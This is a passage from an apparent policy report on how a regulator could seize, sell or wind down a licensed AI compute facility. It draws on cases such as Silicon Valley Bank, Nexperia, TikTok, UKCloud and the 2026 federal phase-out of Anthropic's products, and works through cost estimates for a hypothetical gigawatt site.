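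The law immediately gave the FDIC the powers of the bank's directors and shareholders. By Monday, March 13, it had moved the deposits and nearly all the assets into a bridge bank, which the FDIC can run for two years, or up to five with extensions, while it looks for a buyer. The FDIC brought in a new chief executive and reportedly offered employees 45 days' work at 1.5 times their pay.

But officials made the most expensive decision, to guarantee every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank, over a weekend. On Friday the FDIC had said that customers with uninsured deposits would get part of their money soon and a claim on the rest. By Sunday the government feared runs on other banks, and it used an exception in the law to cover those customers in full.

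Finding a buyer was harder than taking control. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023), the FDIC at first received no realistic offers for the bank, whose loans were concentrated in startups. On March 26 First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, agreed to take all the deposits and loans. It bought $72 billion of assets at a discount of $16.5 billion, and the FDIC kept about $90 billion of other assets to sell later, Fortune (2023) reported. The FDIC also agreed to bear half of any losses above $5 billion on the commercial loans, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Customers noticed little change. The FDIC's *First–Citizens Bank & Trust Company, Raleigh, NC, to Assume All Deposits* (2023) told them to keep using their branches, which opened under the new name on March 27.

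The FDIC first estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion. That was the highest estimate for any sale it had assisted and came to about 12% of the bridge bank's assets, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Deal for failed Silicon Valley carries record estimated cost to FDIC* (2023). The exact cost depends on what the FDIC gets for the assets it kept.

Thousands of banks pay into that fund, but a similar fund for compute facilities would have very few members. If taking over the example facility cost the same share of its $44 billion building cost, the bill would be about $5.3 billion. Five operators of that size would each owe more than $1 billion, or most of a year's profit, for one failure. The authority would probably also need public money or a charge on lenders and large customers.

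### Nexperia

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2019. CMS's *Europe's chip crisis* (2026) reports that Nexperia had been negotiating with the Dutch economics ministry since 2023 and had agreed to protect its technology and restructure. The ministry came to believe that the company was breaking those agreements. In June 2025 American officials also warned that Nexperia might lose access to the US market if its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, stayed in his job, according to court papers cited in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025).

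On September 30, 2025, the minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act. He said Nexperia had improperly transferred production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. His order barred Nexperia for a year from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), he could block or reverse company decisions while normal production continued. The order did not put him in charge of the company.

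Parliament had passed the Act for wars and similar emergencies, and no minister had used it since 1952. The original text, in Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952 ter verzekering van het beschikbaar blijven* (1952), lets a minister order people to keep goods where they are and maintain them. Its definition of goods includes intangible property, so it could be used for patents and designs. If an owner disobeys, the minister can have the work done at the owner's expense, and the owner's staff must help. The 1952 text has no procedure for replacing a chief executive or selling a company. The minister appointed officials to supervise the order only that same day, in a decree published in Staatscourant as *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen* (2025).

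A separate court case changed who ran Nexperia. On October 1 other directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes inside companies. The court suspended Zhang that day. It also appointed an independent director with the deciding vote and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to an administrator. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* stresses that Wingtech's holding company, Yuching, still owns the shares and has only lost its majority of votes. Its one remaining share lets it attend shareholder meetings and receive information.

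Just Auto reports that Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, complaining that judges had ruled "in a single day" without hearing from it. The objection is serious, though advance notice would have given Zhang time to move more assets. In February 2026, after a hearing at which Wingtech's lawyers spoke, the Enterprise Chamber kept the measures in place and ordered an investigation.

### How the takeover split Nexperia

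The minister had used a law meant to keep goods available, but China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which assembled and tested many of its chips. Within weeks, carmakers were running short of chips. Honda had to halt production of some cars and Mercedes-Benz searched for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

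China lifted the ban after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in late October. Karremans suspended his order on November 19. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) described China's steps to restore supplies as "a show of goodwill". Nexperia still had to tell the ministry about transfers of production resources and knowledge between its sites. The court's measures were independent of the order and stayed in force.

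By then Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations were splitting apart. The Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, to the Chinese factory and accused its managers of ignoring instructions. Wingtech's revenue fell 94% in the first half of 2026, according to *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026), a report by the Chinese state media outlet Global Times. Part of that fall came from Wingtech selling its electronics assembly business. Wingtech has said that it may seek compensation under an investment treaty.

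Wingtech is now suing Nexperia entities and managers for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), and Nexperia is suing Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese subsidiaries for $2 billion, according to Infobae's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia y revela demanda de 2.000 millones* (2026). On November 2, 2026, a court in Dongguan, China, barred several Nexperia managers and entities from selling shares, assets or intellectual property. On November 11, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech not to use that ruling to block a search for investors. Wingtech says that the fines for disobeying could reach €300 million and that the Dutch ruling has no effect in China.

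Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials running Nexperia are asking investors whether they would buy a majority or a minority stake. Wingtech says the officials proposed letting it keep the Chinese companies and selling control of the rest, which it calls expropriation. The officials say they are not preparing a majority sale or trying to divide the company.

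Even a law with a clear procedure for replacing managers could not have given the Dutch government control of Nexperia's factories in China. A receiver at a compute facility would have the same problem if the site depended on software or staff that the owner kept in another country. The owner's government could also retaliate by holding back parts.

### TikTok

Congress passed its TikTok law in April 2024 because it feared that China could obtain Americans' data or influence what they saw. ByteDance, the app's Chinese owner, had to sell the American business by January 19, 2025. After that date, app stores could not offer TikTok and hosting companies could not support it. The fine was up to $5,000 for each American user who got access as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was:

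170 million × $5,000 = $850 billion

The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. TikTok shut down its American service late on January 18 and restored it about half a day later, after President-elect Trump promised to delay enforcement. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified that a sale was well advanced. Trump instead issued a year-long series of orders telling the Justice Department not to penalize the companies.

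On January 22, 2026, TikTok announced a joint venture to run the American app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi together hold 45%, other investors hold about 35%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the legal limit of 20%, according to CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban*. Vice President JD Vance valued the venture at about $14 billion. Jacobs reports in *TikTok's long-running US saga ends with a deal that averts a ban* that analysts had valued the American business at $35–50 billion. Much of that gap may be because ByteDance kept parts of the advertising and shopping business.

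### Whether the threat worked

The threat of fines worked very well on the companies that faced them. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores at the deadline and restored it only in mid-February, after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not be penalized. Neither company had done anything wrong, and their business with TikTok was worth far less than the possible fine.

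It worked much less well on ByteDance, which had not sold when the law took effect and then got an extra year. The closure affected users, who protested, lobbied lawmakers and moved to rival apps, and support for the ban in Congress weakened, according to The Tech Portal's *Oracle-led group to take control of TikTok US operations* (2026). Ayres and Braithwaite would have expected this of a penalty as drastic as taking a television station off the air.

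ByteDance gave up majority ownership after resisting since 2020. The law was probably part of the reason, but both governments had to approve the deal and were bargaining over trade at the time. It is doubtful that the deal gave Congress the separation it wanted. The law bars the new owners from cooperating with ByteDance on the recommendation algorithm, yet ByteDance is leasing its algorithm to the venture, which will retrain it on American data. Congress left it to the president to judge whether a sale was good enough. His administration has since lifted the ban on using TikTok on federal devices, according to *Trump lifts TikTok ban on federal devices after ownership transfer* (Sunil, 2026).

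The year without enforcement also left app stores and hosting companies dependent on the president's goodwill, because they were breaking a law that Congress had not repealed. A president could use that dependence to ask them for favors, much as ABC feared the FCC would use its licenses.

If the owner of a compute facility misses a deadline to sell it, the law should have a trustee sell the facility instead of forcing it to close. Competition authorities already use this method. When merging companies miss a deadline to sell part of their business, a trustee can sell it for them, often with no minimum price. This gives the owner a strong reason to find its own buyer in time, and customers don't face a shutdown.

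### What a receiver would need at the example facility

Suppose the authority discovers that the example facility's managers knew about the missing check on copying model weights and hid it for five months. Closing the site would waste $22 million a day, and leaving the same people in charge would be hard to defend. A receiver could keep it running, but only with the following:

- **Staff.** The engineers who run the cooling, networks and chips would have to stay. The receiver should remove the managers under investigation and offer everyone else a bonus.
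- **Power contracts.** The utility and the owner of any on-site generators would have to keep supplying the site and accept the receiver's promise to pay.
- **Chip supply.** Chips fail constantly in a site this large, so the receiver would need spare parts, warranties and any export approvals in its own name.
- **Software.** The site could not assign work to chips or bill customers without the operator's own programs and licenses from other companies.
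- **Access keys.** A departing manager with the only administrator passwords could lock the receiver out, or copy weights after leaving. The operator should deposit sealed backup keys in advance, and the receiver should replace every key on the first day.
- **Customers' model weights.** The receiver would have to protect the weights without acquiring any right to use them. It should list every stored copy, require two people to approve any transfer, and let the customers see the records.

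Paying staff to stay is cheap. If the site has 500 employees who each cost $200,000 a year, adding a 50% bonus to their pay for 45 days costs about $6 million, less than closing the site for seven hours.

Software may be the hardest item if the operator belongs to a large cloud company. The site might rely on the parent's central systems for logins, scheduling and repairs. A receiver who controlled only the building would then be as badly placed as Nexperia's headquarters was without its Chinese plants. The license should require the operator to show each year that the site can run without the parent's systems.

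A full receivership may be more than this breach needs. The Dutch court replaced the chief executive, added a director with the deciding vote and took away the owner's votes, while the rest of the staff stayed in their jobs. At the example facility, a similar order would remove the managers who hid the gap and let the owner keep its property. It would be more likely to work than the order at Nexperia, because the authority can enforce it across the whole site.

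### Paying the owner

The Dutch law requires the state to compensate owners for damage caused by an order, and section 188 of the Atomic Energy Act provides for payment for the use of a seized reactor. The American Constitution also requires just compensation when the government takes private property. But in cases from the 1990s, federal appeals judges refused compensation to the owners of seized banks and savings institutions, reasoning that the owners had entered the business knowing the government could seize their institutions.

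A compute authority would therefore be in a much stronger position if the license included the takeover power from the start. Without a statute, it might have no power to take over a facility. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike, because Congress had not authorized the seizure.

The owner should still get whatever remains after a sale. First Citizens bought Silicon Valley Bank's assets at a discount of about 23%. A buyer who got the same discount on the example facility when it was new would pay:

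$44 billion × 0.77 ≈ $34 billion

A quick sale for $34 billion would repay the $22 billion of debt and leave $12 billion for the owner. Suppose instead that the two sides fought for two years and the chips lost value evenly over five years. The site would be worth about $32 billion and sell for roughly $25 billion, leaving the owner about $3 billion. The two-year delay would cost the owner about $9 billion, nearly as much as the discount on a quick sale.

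### Lenders' right to step in

Lenders to power stations and toll roads often protect themselves with step-in rights. The project's main customers and suppliers agree to warn the lenders before canceling a contract. The lenders then get extra time to fix the problem, run the project through a company of their choice, or transfer it to a new owner.

The example facility's lenders have $22 billion at stake, so they would have a strong reason to find a competent operator quickly, which could spare the government from running the site. But they might also hurry to restore revenue before anyone had repaired the security controls. The authority should approve a list of substitute operators when it grants the license, and keep its monitor on site after a substitute takes over.

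The law should also stop lenders from removing chips that secure their loans. Some AI computing companies have borrowed heavily against their chips. If lenders seized and resold them, the site would close and the chips might end up with an unlicensed operator.

An operator might try to defeat a takeover by filing for bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law generally requires an official holding a bankrupt company's property to return it, unless the court allows otherwise. Banks can't file for bankruptcy, so the FDIC doesn't face this problem. A compute law would have to state whether the receiver or the bankruptcy court has control.

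### Finding a buyer that is not a rival

Few companies could buy a $44 billion site and run it, and most of those already operate large sites. Because the country has only a handful of gigawatt sites, selling one to another operator would concentrate computing power among fewer companies. Regulators have accepted similar concentration in banking. In May 2023 the FDIC sold First Republic, another failed bank, to JPMorgan Chase, already the country's largest bank.

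The AI developer that uses 70% of the example facility might want to buy it, but it would then control the service that 200 smaller companies receive, and some of them may compete with it. Pension and infrastructure funds do not compete with the facility's customers, but they would have to hire an operator. A foreign state's fund could raise the same security concerns that led to the takeover. Abu Dhabi backs MGX, one of TikTok's new owners.

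A temporary operator would give the authority time to look for the right buyer. After the television station WLBT in Mississippi lost its license, a nonprofit group ran it for most of the 1970s while applicants competed for the channel. A compute authority could not wait that long, because the chips would wear out before the sale.

### Keeping the government from using the site

A government-appointed receiver would control one of the country's largest computing sites and the weights of some of its most advanced models. Officials might be tempted to copy the weights, give military work priority or slow down a company they disliked. If officials had been running Anthropic's data centers when the company refused some military uses of its models, they could have offered the computing capacity to a developer more willing to allow those uses.

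A court should therefore appoint the receiver, who should be independent of the licensing authority. The court's order should require the receiver to honor existing contracts and should bar government agencies from using capacity they had not already bought. Customers should keep their own encryption keys where the technology allows, though someone with physical control of the chips might be able to get around the encryption.

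The government also shouldn't profit from the sale. In return for its help, the FDIC received rights worth up to $500 million if First Citizens' shares rose. That reduced the cost to the insurance fund, but a similar arrangement would give a compute authority the same conflict of interest as keeping shares collected through an equity fine.

A takeover also needs an end date. ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026) notes that Germany took control of two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft after the invasion of Ukraine. Germany first took control for six months, then repeatedly extended the period. A compute law could give the receiver 90 days and let a judge extend that once or twice if there was evidence that a sale was close. If no acceptable buyer appeared, the receiver would have to start moving customers elsewhere while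 there was still money to keep the site running.

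## Moving customers off a closed data center: UKCloud

When UKCloud, which hosted computer systems for public bodies, became insolvent in October 2022, British officials had to move its customers elsewhere. They kept the company running during the move, and all the customers had left within four months. UKCloud had not broken a license, but the case shows what moving customers off a cloud provider involves and who pays for it.

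### Why UKCloud failed

UKCloud sold only to the public sector, including health services, police forces and the Ministry of Defence. It was losing that market to Amazon. British public bodies spent £11.7 million with UKCloud in the 2021/22 financial year, and £63 million with Amazon Web Services in the first quarter of 2022, according to The Stack. UKCloud lost £16.5 million on revenue of £38.2 million in the year to March 2020, as Trendall reports in *Cabinet Office warned of ‘serious risk’ to services* (2022).

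The directors asked a court to close the company, according to EY's *UKCloud Limited (“UKC”) and Virtual Infrastructure Group Limited (“VIG”)*. On October 25, 2022, the court ordered its liquidation and put the Official Receiver in charge. The Official Receiver is a public official who handles insolvencies. The court also appointed two special managers from the accounting firm EY to help him run the business.

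### Who kept the servers on

A liquidator usually sells what is left of a company and pays its creditors, which at UKCloud could have meant switching off systems that hospitals and police forces relied on. Quin (2022), the minister responsible, told Parliament in *Notification of Contingent Liabilities* that a normal liquidation could not have protected those services. His department, the Cabinet Office, agreed to cover the Official Receiver's costs and any claims against him so that he could keep the loss-making business open.

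The special managers first promised customers business as usual. About a week into November, they raised prices roughly sevenfold, backdated to the start of the month. A customer that had been paying £50,000 a month now owed more than £350,000. The reason given was that a liquidator may not legally run a company at a loss. Customers who didn't pay had no guarantee that critical services would continue. The managers promised to announce December's prices by November 25, six days before the month began.

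Trendall reported that the government expected to fund the service for about six weeks, until early December. One software supplier to the health service had already studied moving off UKCloud and decided to allow three months for the move. It also complained that large customers could afford the new prices much more easily than small ones.

All cloud services had ended and the customers had moved to other suppliers by February 22, 2023, according to the official notice *Virtual Infrastructure Group Limited and UKCloud Limited*, though it is unclear exactly when the last service stopped. In *Contingent Liabilities*, Quin (2023) said that there had been "no unexpected disruptions to public services", but he was describing his own department's work. The Cabinet Office said most government departments had left before the collapse, so there were fewer customers to move than his statement might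 suggest. There seems to be no public count of those who remained. The nearest figure is UKCloud's 2017 claim to have powered more than 200 public sector projects, reported in Silicon UK's *UKCloud Placed Into ‘Compulsory Liquidation’* (2022).

The government provided £20 million on the first day. The Cabinet Office (2024) told a parliamentary committee that the government had recovered only £2.5 million by April 2024 and had first estimated the total cost at up to £40 million. The £17.5 million not yet recovered was more than public bodies had spent with UKCloud in 2021/22. The final cost was uncertain because the Official Receiver was still selling assets. Quin's statement that there would probably be no cost to the public covered only the promise to pay claims against the Official Receiver.

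### 2e2's customers and their ten days

2e2, another British technology company, collapsed in January 2013 without a government guarantee. The administrators, outside accountants who run an insolvent company, spent the cash they had available to keep it going and ran out within about a week. They then asked customers for £940,000 to run the data centers from February 6 to 15, according to Digital Health. Computer Weekly's *2e2 datacentre administrators hold customers' data to £1m ransom* (2013) gives the total as £960,000. The Register's *Stricken 2e2 threatens data centres* (2013) reports that the largest customers were each asked for £40,000 and small ones for £4,000.

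Customers had until 5 p.m. on February 8 to agree. Otherwise, the administrators warned, they would have to stop "without any managed wind-down". They also said that returning everyone's data could take up to 16 weeks, so the customers were being asked to pay for ten days of a job that might last 112. At the same daily cost, the whole job would have come to:

£940,000 ÷ 10 × 112 ≈ £10.5 million

A buyer, Daisy Group, appeared on the last of the ten days. It took over running the data centers, kept all 150 of their staff and still had several hundred customers, according to The Register's *Daisy Group battles to keep 2e2 managed services user base* (2013). But the largest customer, a health service trust, had left, as had the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads. One analyst suspected that the seller had paid Daisy to take the business.

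Both companies sent their customers emergency bills. The main difference was that public money kept UKCloud's service running long enough for its customers to move, while 2e2's customers relied on one another to pay. Each large customer that left made 2e2's site harder for the rest to fund.

### Plans that regulators require in advance

Large American banks must file resolution plans, also called living wills, which explain how they could go through bankruptcy without seriously damaging the financial system. Regulators can punish a bank for a bad plan. In December 2016 they barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking units or buying nonbank businesses until it corrected its plan, which it did the following spring. Such plans have been tested less in real failures. Swiss authorities had a plan ready for Credit Suisse in March 2023 but arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead.

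The NRC makes reactor owners show that they will have enough money to decommission the plant, usually by building up a trust fund outside their control. Owners have used these funds to dismantle several reactors, including Maine Yankee by 2005. The funds cover cleaning up the site but not helping the people who bought the plant's electricity.

DORA requires financial firms to test their exit plans for services that support their most important work. Their contracts must also require the supplier to keep serving them during a transition period. A supplier without money or a license may be unable to do this. No large cloud provider appears to have failed since the law took effect in January 2025.

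The EU Data Act gives all cloud customers a right to switch providers. As enacted, it lets a customer leave with at most two months' notice and normally gives the provider 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve data. From January 12, 2027, providers may not charge for switching. The switching rules have applied only since September 2025, so there is little evidence yet of how well they work. They deal with one customer leaving a healthy provider and don't guarantee that other providers will have room when 201 customers leave at once.

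### The 2026 phase-out of Anthropic's products

American federal agencies had to replace an AI supplier under a deadline after President Trump ordered them on February 27, 2026, to stop using Anthropic's technology. He told them to stop "immediately" but gave some, including the Pentagon, six months to do so, according to CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology*.

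The easiest moves took days. About 100 Treasury engineers switched to other coding tools without trouble, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The State Department's chatbot already worked with several companies' models, though the department replaced Claude with OpenAI's much older GPT-4.1, according to The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup*. Two NASA chatbots had no obvious substitute. The health department turned Claude off immediately but kept users' history, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

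The Pentagon took more than seven months to stop using Claude. It confirmed on October 5, over a month after its deadline, that it had stopped, and people familiar with the matter said staff had still been using Claude the week before. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that Claude was built into Maven, the department's main system for organizing intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official, took the delay as evidence that such tools "are not just plug and play".

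She is probably right, but technical difficulty may not explain all of it. Staff who liked Claude had little reason to hurry while the country was at war with Iran and the courts were still considering whether the government's restrictions were lawful. A California judge ruled against the wider restrictions on August 27, and an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own ban on September 25, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

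Some of the work may also have been wasted. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) reports that on October 27 Anthropic announced a new agreement to sell Claude to civilian agencies at a discount. An authority that suspends a compute license for a few weeks should therefore avoid pushing customers into a permanent move.

The government also needed help from the company it was punishing. Defense Secretary Hegseth told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon during the six months, and Trump threatened criminal consequences if it didn't cooperate. A compute license could require its holder to help customers leave, so officials wouldn't have to improvise threats.

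### How long the example facility would take to empty

The agencies were changing software, and the new suppliers already had chips. Customers of the example facility would also have to find chips, which would probably take longer than moving their files. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could transfer in under half an hour. If the customers together stored 100 petabytes of other data, a 400-gigabit connection would take about 23 days to transfer it.

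For the chips, assume that each of the other four gigawatt sites has 5% of its capacity free, or 20% of one site in total. Assume too that new construction makes another 5% of a site available each month. Both numbers are guesses. The wait is then:

(share of capacity to move − 20%) ÷ 5% a month

The 200 smaller customers use 30% of the site, so they would wait two months for chips. Half of the AI developer's share serves its own users, and moving that half too would bring the total to 65% and the wait to nine months. Moving its training as well would take 16 months. If new space became available at only 2% of the site's capacity a month, the nine-month wait would grow to almost two years, and selling the site to another operator would make far more sense than emptying it.

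Trucking the old chips to new buildings would help only if those buildings had spare power and cooling.

### A wind-down plan for the example facility

The plan below starts on the day the authority revokes the license. It assumes that ten of the smaller customers, using 2% of capacity, run services whose failure could injure people, such as hospital systems.

| Work | Share of capacity | What happens | Deadline |
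|---|---|---|---|
| The AI developer's training | 35% | Stops, and resumes only at another licensed site | First day |
| Ten customers whose outage could injure people | 2% | Switch to copies already installed elsewhere | 30 days |
| The other 190 smaller customers | 28% | Export their data and move as space appears | 4 months |
| The AI developer's service to its own users | 35% | Moves in stages, with the least urgent products closing first | 9 months |

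Four months for the smaller customers is about what UKCloud's customers had, and close to the 16 weeks in 2e2's letter. Every customer would have a reason to claim its case is urgent, so the authority should decide the ranking when it grants the license. The AI developer would also have to rank its own users, because a hospital might depend on the site through one of the developer's products without appearing on the operator's customer list.

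The five large operators could share the reserved capacity. If each kept 0.5% of its site free, the other four could take the ten urgent customers when one site closed. Each operator would give up about $50 million a year in revenue.

Running the site would be cheap compared with building it. Power at normal use costs $1.6 million a day, 500 staff cost about $0.3 million, and spare parts, security and insurance are assumed to cost another $0.6 million. The total of $2.5 million a day is about 9% of normal revenue, so the site, unlike UKCloud, could charge its remaining customers ordinary prices until nearly all of them had left. This works only if the revenue is spent on power and staff before any goes to the lenders, and the license should require the lenders to accept that order in advance.

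The operator should also prepay for a period with no revenue at all, in case customers stop paying or a court freezes its accounts:

90 days × $2.5 million = $225 million

If the operator could otherwise earn 10% on that money, the reserve would cost it about $23 million a year, or 1.5% of its margin. The reserve should be separate from the $500 million deposit suggested earlier, because an operator losing its license may already have forfeited that deposit.

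A thief could copy a model in the same half hour that a legitimate export takes. During a wind-down, staff are leaving and large transfers out of the building are normal, so a theft would be easier to hide. The two-person rule for transfers should stay in force, and the monitor should check that the weights have reached the right customer. The operator would then delete the old copies and their decryption keys, but keep the transfer records for investigators. Chips should leave only after someone has wiped or destroyed any attached storage and matched the chips' serial numbers to an inventory. The authority should also approve each buyer.

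A written plan also needs to be tested. The authority could require the operator to move a few customers to the reserved capacity for one weekend each year, and could refuse to let the site expand if the test failed, much as regulators restricted Wells Fargo over its living will.

### Making the threat believable

A tested wind-down plan makes the threat of revocation more believable because revocation would do less harm to customers, while the owner would still lose the business. This partly answers Baldwin and Black's objection that some licensees are too important to lose their licenses.

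It answers the objection much better for the 200 smaller customers than for the AI developer. No plan can quickly supply enough spare chips to replace a third of a gigawatt site, so the operator might still expect officials to back down to protect the developer's users. The authority would be more convincing if it threatened to stop training at once and close the rest over nine months.

Easy exit also has a drawback, which is that customers may leave at the first public warning, as 2e2's largest customers did while its future was uncertain. If the AI developer left, the site would lose 70% of its revenue before anyone had proved a breach. The operator would therefore fear even a mild warning, but officials might also be reluctant to issue one. They could reduce the risk of customers leaving by stating in the warning that the wind-down money is in place and that service will continue for at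 least the notice period.

### When there is no time for a plan

Some dangers can't wait nine months, or even a day. One rough test compares the expected harm from each extra day of operation with the $22 million a day that closure wastes. With the earlier assumption that stolen weights would do $50 billion of harm, immediate closure is worthwhile when the daily chance of a theft that closure would prevent is above:

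$22 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.044%, or about 1 in 2,300

The missing second-person check raised the chance of theft by one percentage point over 150 days, or about 0.007 percentage points a day. That is well below the threshold, even before counting what customers would lose in a sudden closure. An intruder inside the network copying files would raise the daily risk far above the threshold.

Even then, the authority should first cut the site's outside connections or block access to the weights if either would stop the theft. It would need to shut everything down only if it couldn't trust the systems that enforce those limits, for example because the intruder controlled them. The ten urgent customers could then switch to their copies elsewhere, but the other 191 would lose service that day, as users of Anthropic's Fable 5 did in June 2026. The $225 million reserve would still pay guards and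 engineers to return customers' data after the chips had stopped.
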